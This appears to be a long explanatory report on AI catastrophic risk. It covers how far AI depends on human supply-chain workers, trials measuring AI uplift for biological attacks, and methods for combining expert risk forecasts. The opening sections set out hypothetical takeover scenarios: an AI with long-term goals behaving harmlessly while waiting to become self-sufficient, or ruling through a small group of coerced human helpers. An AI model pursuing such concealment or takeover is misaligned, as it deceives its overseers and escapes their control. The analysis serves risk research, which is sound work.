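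Passing this threshold would not make AI self-sufficient, because people could still be mining the ores and making the chips. Estimates of when humanoids might outnumber people vary greatly with the assumptions, and only a deliberately extreme scenario puts the date as early as 2050. AI might need far fewer robots than that to be self-sufficient. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the relevant human abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. If ten million were enough, the wait would be much shorter.

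### What chip makers know but have not written down

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Lee thinks that if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a certain fault. An AI that had read every textbook would face much the same problem.

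Cotra gives two answers. Companies may train AI on exactly this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, so AI would already have it when needed. Or AI may become so good at learning that it can do an unfamiliar job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The second answer is more speculative. Sudden human extinction would also be a bigger problem for it, because trial and error takes time and the power might fail before the AI had learned enough.

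Whether companies will train AI on tacit knowledge depends on what they would gain. Lee doubts that replacing a chip factory's staff would make it run much faster, and he expects most routine tasks there are already automated. Cotra replies that the gain would come from building more factories instead. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, can supply, and experienced workers are scarce, particularly in the United States. Lee accepts that more factories would be profitable and that people will push for this kind of automation.

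But Collier raised a harder case, the thousands of more ordinary products that chip factories also depend on. Automating any one of them may bring little profit. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to make these products, just as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together from one broad body of training data. Her forecast therefore depends on general-purpose robots, the part of the technology furthest from working.

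### How few people would be enough?

Complete independence is a late milestone, and Cotra thinks weaker ones will matter more for policy. She asked Lee about a population of AI systems that needed only a thousand people with no special skills, who would wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions. Lee agreed that AI could direct a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace people. He hopes people would refuse to take part. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a more ordinary version of the same stage, in which AI systems design robots and manage the human workers who build them, until the machines can expand industry without human labour.

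Lee and Cotra disagree about how many people such a society would need. Lee thinks it would need tens of millions, because the jobs left for people are scattered across the world. Somebody has to climb the telephone pole or crawl under the floor to connect a cable. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, somebody has to be there when the robot gets stuck. Cotra thinks that millions of robots might need only thousands of human helpers.

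Cotra's own guess is that tens of millions of people are necessary to sustain today's AI systems. If the true figure were 30 million, automating 99% of the work would still leave 300,000 people essential, and automating 99.99% would leave 3,000. Waymo's experience suggests that going from 99% to 99.99% can be the slow part. Cotra thinks the number matters because an AI that needed only hundreds or thousands of people could rely on a small group of willing or coerced helpers, while one that needed millions would depend on the cooperation of much of society.

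Cotra gives some weight to the possibility that superintelligent systems would keep themselves running with something radically different from robots, such as tiny self-replicating machines based partly on biology. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades. Engineers can build aircraft that outperform birds in many ways, but they are still nowhere near building a bird that lands on a branch. The disagreement is about how much a superintelligence could invent and how fast, so evidence from robot factories can't settle it. A slowdown in robotics would also lower Cotra's estimate less than someone might expect, because the estimate doesn't depend only on robots.

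### Catastrophes that the argument does not prevent

The supply-chain argument makes it very implausible, for now, that an AI would suddenly cause human extinction to further its long-term goals. Both Cotra and Lee think that today's AI systems depend on huge numbers of people. Lee forecasts that this dependence will probably protect people for decades, while Cotra thinks the protection might be gone by 2031.

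AI systems' need for human workers gives much less protection against a loss of control in which people stay alive and keep working. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world, and hold on to it, while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Human rulers have always depended on their subjects' labour. Workers at any essential step would have some power because they could refuse to continue, but they would have to know that they had lost control and be able to organise. A strike by chip makers would also be slow to take effect, because existing chips would last for years, and a strike by power workers would cut off everyone else's electricity too.

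The argument also does not apply to misuse. A person or group that wanted to cause mass death with an AI's help would only need the AI to run long enough to help them, and would not care whether it ran afterwards.

The argument is weaker for catastrophes with survivors, but it still has some force. An AI that needed human labour would have reason to avoid a disaster that wrecked industry, even if billions of people survived. It would not have the same reason to protect everybody, because tens of millions of workers are around 1% of humanity or less. However, those workers depend on farmers, doctors and many others who would not be counted as data-centre staff.

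An AI with long-term goals could also wait. Suppose it puts its chance of surviving without people at 10% today and 90% in ten years. Waiting would be the better choice unless it thought people were more than 89% likely to stop or replace it in the meantime. While it waited, it would have a strong reason to seem harmless, so years of good behaviour would be weak evidence about its intentions. Meanwhile, companies would be automating mines, factories and power stations for ordinary commercial reasons.

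People could use the same years to improve their ability to detect and correct such a system. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole AI supply chain, estimate how many people it still needs, and track that number as it falls. She also warns against putting off safety measures until AI is obviously self-sufficient, because a takeover might be possible before then.

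## Does AI make a biological attack easier to carry out?

AI's dependence on human workers does not protect against misuse, but a lack of skill can hold an attacker back. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. Trials can measure how much of that skill AI supplies beyond what the internet already offers, but not whether anyone would attempt an attack.

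The first trials found little evidence that AI helped. In a RAND study published in 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked small teams to plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had the internet and an AI chatbot, while others had only the internet. Judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, and even the plans written with AI had major flaws. The chatbots were public versions that sometimes refused to help, so the result reflects their safeguards as well as their knowledge. In the same year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, using a less restricted version of GPT-4. Both groups did slightly better with AI, but the gains were small enough to be due to chance.

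### What a written test leaves out

About a year later, in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions from the virologists' own specialties, according to METR. Experts average 22% on the test, which comes from the biosecurity group SecureBio. AI scores have kept rising, and in April 2026 Anthropic reported 57% for its Claude Mythos Preview, up from 48% for its previous best model.

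These scores are good evidence of what the models know, but weaker evidence of what a person could do with them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write the questions, in precise technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. Written tests also leave out tacit knowledge, such as how to keep a steady hand or judge by eye whether living cells are healthy. And the tests have no comparison group, so they cannot measure uplift.

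Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology benchmark tasks are no longer informative. Recent progress has come mainly on difficult tasks that they think matter more for real-world risk, so an average score across all tasks could hide it.

Newer tests try to resemble laboratory work more closely. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because the tidy charts in scientific papers may not show how ambiguous everyday results are. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records a real laboratory had when it faced a decision and asked them to choose the next step. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose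 the right next one, though a one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the knowledge. An expert working with such an agent might supply that hint, but a novice probably could not.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest trial of what novices can do with AI in a real laboratory. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical instruction. The scientists assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

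The tasks were proxies for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks unrelated so nobody could combine the products into something dangerous. The main measure was whether a participant passed all three core tasks.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
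| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

In the bottom row, four people succeeded with AI and five without. If one more had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, the AI group would have had the higher success rate. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's 6.6% success rate, that interval corresponds to a true success rate with AI of about 1.6% to 17%. The trial is therefore some evidence that mid-2025 AI did not multiply novices' chances many times over, but it cannot rule out a doubling.

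Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates in both groups (19% without AI and 40% with it), and outside forecasters had also expected a bigger effect. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Its finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI makes no difference.

The individual tasks are more informative because more people passed them. The AI group did better on four of the five. Its lead in growing cells fell just short of statistical significance, but among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% passed this task with AI and 63% without, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks at once, so one significant result is weaker evidence than it would be alone.

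When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. These results are not independent, because anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones. The researchers also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The most likely reading is that AI gives a modest benefit, but it may give none.

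A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory supports the same conclusion. Romero-Severson and colleagues gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a standard, harmless procedure that took three days. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed it, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. This difference could easily be due to chance. If four of the ten would have succeeded with or without AI, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group 26% of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck.

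The researchers at Los Alamos doubt that trials like theirs should aim for statistical significance, and would rather watch closely how AI helps or misleads people. In early tests, one version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one, a problem that a written test would not have revealed.

### Success at one task goes with success at another

The Active Site results also contain a real case of the correlated steps described in the section on how arguments are built. Someone who knew only the success rates for the three core tasks might estimate the chance of passing all three by multiplying them:

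AI group: 0.69 × 0.16 × 0.18 ≈ 2.0%

Internet group: 0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12 ≈ 1.2%

The observed success rates were 5.2% for the AI group and 6.6% for the internet group. Multiplication would have understated the first by a factor of more than two and the second by a factor of more than five, and it would have wrongly put the AI group ahead.

Some of this correlation comes from the study's design. Participants could attempt the virus task only after they had succeeded at growing cells, so everyone who passed the virus task had also passed the cell task. Multiplying only the pass rates for the virus and DNA tasks accounts for this and gives 2.8% and 2.2%. At those rates, about four people should have passed everything, but nine did.

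The remaining gap probably reflects differences between people. Somebody who is careful and persistent at one task is likely to be so at the next. Also, 25 participants left early or missed too many sessions, which lowered success on every task at once. With only nine successes, chance may also explain part of the gap.

The average novice is therefore a misleading guide to the risk of an attack. Most participants had almost no chance of finishing, while a few had a fairly good one. If the people who attempted an attack were mostly like those few, an estimate based on average success rates would overstate how hard the attack is.

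### Novices do much better at a computer

Researchers at the company Scale AI and at SecureBio found far more uplift on tasks that people can do entirely on a computer (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested novices on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

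The lower end of that interval is just above the upper end of Active Site's, which runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The figures are not strictly comparable, because one study measured accuracy and the other measured completed tasks. But both used models of the same generation, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the difference is unlikely to come from one study having much better AI. It more likely comes from the work and the people doing it.

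The computer study has its own weaknesses, including its small size of 57 participants. Ten people without science backgrounds answered most of the written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, did the programming tasks, usually one each. Some participants had experience evaluating AI models, which most novices lack. A ratio also doesn't show the starting point. A novice who goes from 5% to 21% correct has improved about fourfold but still gets most answers wrong.

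Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The result shows that AI can make up for much missing knowledge on written problems, but not that the novices had become as capable as experts.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

One explanation for the poor laboratory results is that AI can explain a technique but cannot give anyone the manual skill to perform it. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because novices learn more from watching a technique than from reading about it. Between the second week and the eighth, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

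Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a second explanation. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one core task, which began with choices that participants could make at a computer. The original records credited 56 people with choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several options at once and then used a wrong one. Only 29 had tried an approach that could have worked. Twelve of the 56 completed the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part might be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that had made this part look like the main obstacle.

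The AI had often given these novices wrong advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. If that is right, a repeat of the trial could show more uplift even if novices' manual skills were no better.

Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. If all of them had received good advice and 41% had then succeeded, roughly 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. Even 32% would be less than double the 18% that the internet group achieved without any AI.

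### Trained biologists and the models of 2026

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety document Anthropic published with the model) reports trials in which biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons used a version of the model without its usual safeguards.

In the first trial, participants had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for a difficult piece of published virus work. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, while the 10 who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, made 6.6. The six who had only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. Nobody produced a complete procedure, and the best attempt contained two critical errors.

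The groups were small and the conditions varied. Users of an older model, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than users of its successor, possibly because they had four days instead of three to complete the 16 hours. The drop to 4.3 may therefore overstate or understate the improvement between models.

Errors of this kind can fall for a long time before any attempt succeeds, and then successes can quickly become common. Suppose the 18 possible errors are independent and equally likely. At an average of 4.3 errors, the chance of making none is 0.7%. Anthropic would regard an average below 1.8 as notable, and at 1.8 the chance of making none is 15%. Cutting errors by a little more than half would therefore make error-free procedures about 20 times as common. Errors are likely to cluster in the weaker attempts, so the real increase would be less abrupt. Anthropic stresses that even a perfect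 written procedure would be hard to carry out.

In the second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop detailed plans for a biological catastrophe. Outside experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the AI and likely to succeed. They noticed the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea instead of challenging it. The experts could compare the plans with those made using earlier models, but because all ten participants had the model, they could not measure how much more it helped than the internet alone.

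Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to rate how much the model could help an attacker, on a scale from 0 to 4. The median was 2, which indicates that the model would save an expert a meaningful amount of time. Two biologists gave it a 3, which indicates help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4.

Developers have become less confident since then. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was still below its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for September's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes extra safeguards on the general release that block some biology tasks. OpenAI treats its August 2026 models as having "High" capability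 in biology and chemistry.

These classifications are decisions about precautions, so they are weaker evidence of uplift than a trial would be. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed even the lower threshold, which covers known weapons, but it applied strong safeguards anyway. This is reasonable when a company cannot rule out a danger, but it does not show that a novice could use the model to produce a weapon.

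### Whose uplift matters most?

Novices attract attention because there are so many of them, but people with training start much closer to success. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists in the relevant field would mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting.

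Some evidence supports each part of this, but little of it comes from laboratories. In OpenAI's 2024 study, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of ten among biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 among students, though neither gain was statistically significant. Several of Anthropic's specialists thought Mythos Preview helped most in areas the user knew least about. One warned that people may also be worse at spotting the model's errors outside their own field, which would make it seem more helpful there than it is. Active Site found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI, but all its participants had very little experience.

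OpenAI has shown that AI can contribute to skilled laboratory work. In a project it described in December 2025, GPT-5 proposed changes to a harmless laboratory procedure, scientists carried them out, and the model used the results to suggest further improvements. An expert was at the bench throughout, so the project is some evidence of what AI might do for a competent team but little evidence of what it would do for novices.

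A large relative increase in novices' chances can also mean a small increase in danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI triples a novice's chance of completing some project, from 0.1% to 0.3%, and raises an expert's by half, from 20% to 30%. AI then adds 0.2 percentage points to each novice's chance and ten to each expert's, so it would take 50 novices trying to add as much expected success as one expert. Whether novices or experts add more danger therefore depends on how many of each would try, which no uplift trial measures.

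Trials with experts are also harder to run, even though experts are the people AI might bring nearest to a catastrophic capability. The METR post, by a co-author of the Active Site trial, explains that expert teams are difficult to recruit and that success is hard to define when the work is new. A researcher can check whether a novice has followed an established method, but it is much less clear how to score an original design without building it. Dangerous research also needs closer oversight.

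### Do trials understate what people would do in real life?

Participants in a trial may get less out of AI than a determined person would. In the Active Site trial, they had only eight weeks, could not study the tasks at home, and received only four hours of training in using AI. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image to ask what had gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often did better than novices using AI, which suggests that the novices did not get the best results the models could produce.

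By 2026 that gap may have narrowed, at least for trained people. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical errors when Anthropic had it attempt the virus procedure alone, compared with 4.3 for the biologists who used it. With only five runs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

In the Active Site trial, novices who used AI models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so more use may not help as much as one would expect. They may have used the models badly, or people may have turned to AI more when they were already struggling.

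Other features of the trials made the work easier than it would be in real life. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and simplified some of the tasks. Participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project or hide what they were doing. The researchers also turned off the safety filters that the public normally faces. Those filters were not always much of an obstacle in 2025, when 90% of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. Developers have since strengthened them.

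The METR post concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect. The biases do not simply cancel, because supplying a laboratory raises success rates in both groups, while participants' poor use of AI reduces the difference between them. A trial could therefore overstate how often novices would succeed and still understate how much AI would help.

### How quickly the results go out of date

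Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and the models they tested are now about a year and a half old. The trial remains the best evidence on how much AI helped novices with laboratory work in mid-2025, but it is much weaker evidence about AI now, particularly if wrong advice was a large part of the problem.

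The internet group's results should last longer, because they provide a baseline that researchers had disagreed about. They show that most novices fail at this kind of work even with a good laboratory, but that a few can manage it without AI. Researchers can compare newer models against that baseline in future trials, although novices will also become more used to working with AI.

The METR post proposes running a large trial about every six months and giving each new model quick written tests. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark. Staff and time are bigger obstacles than money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, but companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

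A six-month gap may be tolerable for a model that runs on its developer's own computers, because the developer can tighten the safeguards if a trial reveals a problem. The gap is harder to accept for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, because by the time a trial showed dangerous uplift, people would already have copies that nobody could take back.

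## How are expert judgements drawn out and combined?

Researchers have to ask experts about things that trials cannot measure, such as how many people would attempt an attack, and the answers depend partly on how they ask. Colson and Cooke (2018) write in *Expert Elicitation* that the ideal question has an answer that could be measured in theory but not in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is to people. They warn that nobody may have expertise in predicting outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour. An AI catastrophe would depend on what developers, attackers and governments do. A good procedure can remove avoidable errors from experts' answers, but it can't supply knowledge that none of them has.

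### Asking once and asking in rounds

In a one-off survey, researchers send each person a questionnaire to answer privately, then publish a summary of the answers, often the median. Surveys are cheap enough to reach thousands of people, and because respondents never meet, no senior figure can sway the others. But respondents have little reason to think for long, and nobody finds out if they read a question in different ways.

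The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, adds feedback. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately writes an estimate with reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values. The experts revise their answers, and the cycle repeats. Anonymity makes it easier for junior researchers to contradict famous ones, and for famous ones to back down without embarrassment. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) says that three rounds typically take three to four months.

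The method can also produce false agreement. If a panellist moves from 20% to 5% after learning that everyone else said 1%, readers can't tell whether the panellist was persuaded by a good argument or by discomfort at disagreeing with the group. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, warn that methods which seek consensus may make a group look more certain than its members are. They also found that "consensus" has meant anything from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority avoids having to define consensus by fixing the number of rounds in advance and combining the experts' final answers.

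### Four questions instead of one

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a version of Delphi in which experts talk to each other but don't have to agree. Each expert first investigates a question and answers it alone. A facilitator then shows the experts the group's anonymous answers, and they discuss the evidence and what the question means. Each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these second estimates mathematically. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used the protocol to score emerging issues and kept the scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure would not distort them.

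For each quantity, an expert gives four answers:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
4. how confident they are that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values

People who have to give an 80% range usually make it too narrow. In the four-step version they choose a range and then say how sure of it they are, and the organisers rescale every range to the same confidence level. For a best guess B, a lowest value L and a confidence of C%, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, calculate the lower end of an 80% range as

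B − (B − L) × 80 ÷ C

and the upper end in the same way. Suppose an expert's best guess for a risk is 1%, with a range from 0.2% to 5% and a confidence of 50%. The rescaled range runs from −0.28% to 7.4%. Since a risk can't be negative, the organisers would cut it off at zero. This rescaling works poorly for very small probabilities, where an expert may be unsure how many zeros to write. Hemming and colleagues tell participants to change any rescaled range that doesn't match what they believe.

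The four questions reduce overconfidence but don't eliminate it. In the original test, which *How To Survey Confidence* quotes, experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time. The order of the four questions seems to matter little, at least when members of the public answer general-knowledge questions.

Discussion can catch errors that a survey would miss. Hemming and colleagues tried the protocol on 14 forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. The agencies that collect the data had checked the wording, but two questions were still ambiguous, and the facilitator had to clarify them. One participant had estimated that divers would count 60 starfish per survey tow, but withdrew the figure as a mistake during the discussion and replaced it with 0.6. The true value was 0.14. Discussion can also spread errors. A persuasive speaker may convince the group of something false, and having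 people make their second estimates in private won't undo that.

*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* separates estimates of a measurable quantity from probabilities of an event. Ranges suit the first kind of judgement better. If experts estimate the number of starfish in an area, a later count shows whether the number fell within each expert's range. Extinction either happens or doesn't, so no observation could confirm that its probability was between 0.2% and 5%. For a one-off catastrophe, the range mostly shows how unsure the expert feels.

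### Testing the experts first

All the methods so far can give a poor judge as much influence as a good one. In the classical model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues first proposed in 1988, experts also answer calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. For every question, an expert gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The lowest and highest values enclose a 90% range.

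The organisers then calculate two scores. Statistical accuracy is the probability that an expert whose stated chances were correct would do this badly through bad luck. With ten questions, an expert should expect one true value to fall outside their 90% ranges. Colson and Cooke calculate that the chance of three or more doing so is 7%, of four or more 1%, and of five or more 0.2%. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, because an expert could be accurate just by giving uselessly wide ones.

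An expert's weight is proportional to their accuracy score multiplied by their information score, and anyone whose accuracy is below a cut-off gets no weight. Suppose one expert scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for information, while a bolder expert scores 0.005 and 3. The products are 0.5 and 0.015, so even without a cut-off the first expert would get 97% of the weight.

Weighting experts by their answers to calibration questions reduces the influence of overconfident experts with impressive credentials, but it can give a few experts all the weight. Colson and Cooke report that in a study of invasive species in the American Great Lakes, nine experts answered 13 calibration questions and only two received any weight. In 15 of 33 studies, one version of the weighting model relied on a single expert. Soares and colleagues add that the weighting may favour people who are well informed but biased.

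The hardest problem in applying this method to AI risk is finding suitable calibration questions, because skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores may not carry over to predicting catastrophes. Colson and Cooke say that readers will reject the weights if they don't think the calibration questions test the relevant ability, and with AI, readers would often have good reason to reject them.

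### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Organisers can also pay people to be accurate, but a prize for a forecast about 2100 comes too late, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to address this problem in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to an account Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the tournament had four stages, in which participants made their own forecasts and then refined them in teams. They wrote down their reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for good ones.

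For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, scoring higher the closer their prediction was. This is meant to give people a reason to work hard on long-range questions, because someone who expects the others to think carefully can best predict their answers by thinking carefully too.

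But reciprocal scoring also rewards knowledge of conventional opinion. An expert who correctly spots a danger that everyone else has missed gains nothing unless they persuade the others. Knowing the other forecasters helps too. Superforecasters scored better overall, but only because they were better at predicting each other, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together. People with high reciprocal scores tend to make more accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether this is also true of long-range forecasts.

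### Forecasts that begin with "if"

Two people may disagree about the risk from AI only because one expects powerful systems in 2035 and the other in 2100. Conditional forecasts separate that disagreement from disagreement about how dangerous the systems would be. The organisers ask for the probability of a catastrophe E on the assumption that some event A happens, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. A consistent forecaster's answers must then satisfy

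P(E) = P(E | A) × P(A) + P(E | not A) × P(not A)

so the organisers can check them against each other.

The check works only if E means the same thing throughout. After the tournament, superforecasters who had put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.225% gave a 1% risk of extinction if AGI arrived by 2070. The formula implies that a person with both views could give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance. But the 0.225% was the risk that AI would cause extinction or reduce the population below 5,000, while the 1% was the risk of extinction from any cause, so the formula doesn't strictly apply.

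A conditional forecast is also easy to misread as a claim about cause and effect. A world with AGI by 2070 probably differs from ours in other ways, such as faster science and fewer wars that interrupt it. If the condition is never met, nobody can score the forecast.

In adversarial collaboration, people who disagree use conditional forecasts to examine their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute used this method with worried and sceptical forecasters. Each side explains the other's arguments until both accept the explanation, and names events that would change its mind. It then forecasts those events and says how it would update. This makes it harder to misrepresent opponents or to hold a view that no evidence could change. For example, a worried forecaster might put the risk at 20%, give a warning sign a 50% chance of appearing by 2030, and say they would move to 36% if it did.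 They would then have to drop to 4% if it didn't, because the two possible forecasts must average 20%.

The organisers choose participants because they disagree with each other, so their average judgement is a poor guide to what experts in general think. Participants who know they were invited to represent a side may also find it harder to change their minds.

### Turning five forecasts into one

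Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The median is the middle forecast, 1%. The mean is

(0.1 + 0.5 + 1 + 10 + 50) ÷ 5 = 61.6 ÷ 5 ≈ 12.3%

The geometric mean of odds takes a little more work. The odds for a probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), so the five forecasts become about 0.0010, 0.0050, 0.0101, 0.1111 and 1. Multiplying them and taking the fifth root gives

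(0.0010 × 0.0050 × 0.0101 × 0.1111 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0224

and converting back to a probability gives 0.0224 ÷ 1.0224, or about 2.2%. A journalist could therefore report the same five opinions as a risk of 1%, 2% or 12%. The rules also respond very differently when one expert takes a more extreme view:

| | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 1% | 12.3% | 2.2% |
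| Highest forecast rises from 50% to 99% | 1% | 22.1% | 5.3% |
| Lowest forecast falls from 0.1% to one in a million | 1% | 12.3% | 0.6% |

The median best describes what a typical expert thinks, and a typing error or a joke answer barely affects it. But it doesn't reflect how high a worried minority's estimates are, which is a serious loss if they know something the others don't.

The mean is appropriate for a reader who thinks one of the five experts is right but doesn't know which. Each expert then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the overall probability is the mean of their forecasts. The mean's weakness is that the highest forecasts dominate it. Here the most worried expert's forecast contributes ten of the 12.3 percentage points.

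The geometric mean of odds makes sense if an expert's odds are about as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It also handles new evidence consistently, because a discovery that doubles every expert's odds doubles the combined odds too. But one extremely confident sceptic can greatly lower the result, and a single forecast of 0% makes it zero whatever the other experts forecast.

Averages have a further problem when experts estimate quantities with no upper limit, such as deaths or dollars. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' errors vary so widely that the average may never stabilise, however many experts the organisers ask.

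Combining ranges is harder still. Suppose one expert's range for a risk is 0% to 2% and another's is 40% to 60%. Averaging the ends, as Hemming and colleagues do, gives 20% to 31%, which both experts would reject. Colson and Cooke prefer to average the experts' whole probability distributions, which here would leave one peak near 1% and another near 50%. They find that averaging the ends performs substantially worse. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) similarly found that taking the median of a combined distribution was 46% better than combining the experts' separate medians.

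### What distorts the answers

People who see a number before they answer tend to stay too close to it, a bias called anchoring. Hemming and colleagues therefore gave participants past data only when it was public and necessary to clarify a question. Murray and colleagues, who use IDEA to estimate AI risks, instead provide as much context as they can, including how often similar events have happened. Both choices are reasonable, because past frequencies are a useful starting point if the future resembles the past but can mislead experts if AI has changed the situation.

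The answer categories can also change the result. When a questionnaire lists several outcomes and the answers must add up to 100%, many people give every outcome some probability and move their answers towards equal shares. Suppose a respondent thinks the chance of a bad outcome is 10% but moves a fifth of the way towards equal shares. With two categories, "bad" and "not bad", they would answer 18%. If the researchers split "bad" into three categories and left "not bad" as one, the same person's total for bad outcomes would be 23%. Asking about the catastrophe by itself avoids this effect, though the respondent may then forget to consider the alternatives.

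Very small probabilities are hard to estimate because few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. A form that accepts only whole percentages forces someone who believes 0.2% to choose between 0% and 1%. Errors also tend to raise the mean, because an estimate of a probability near zero can be too high by much more than it can be too low. If 95 people correctly answer 0.01% and five carelessly enter 10%, the median is still 0.01%, but the mean is 0.51%, about 50 times the correct answer.

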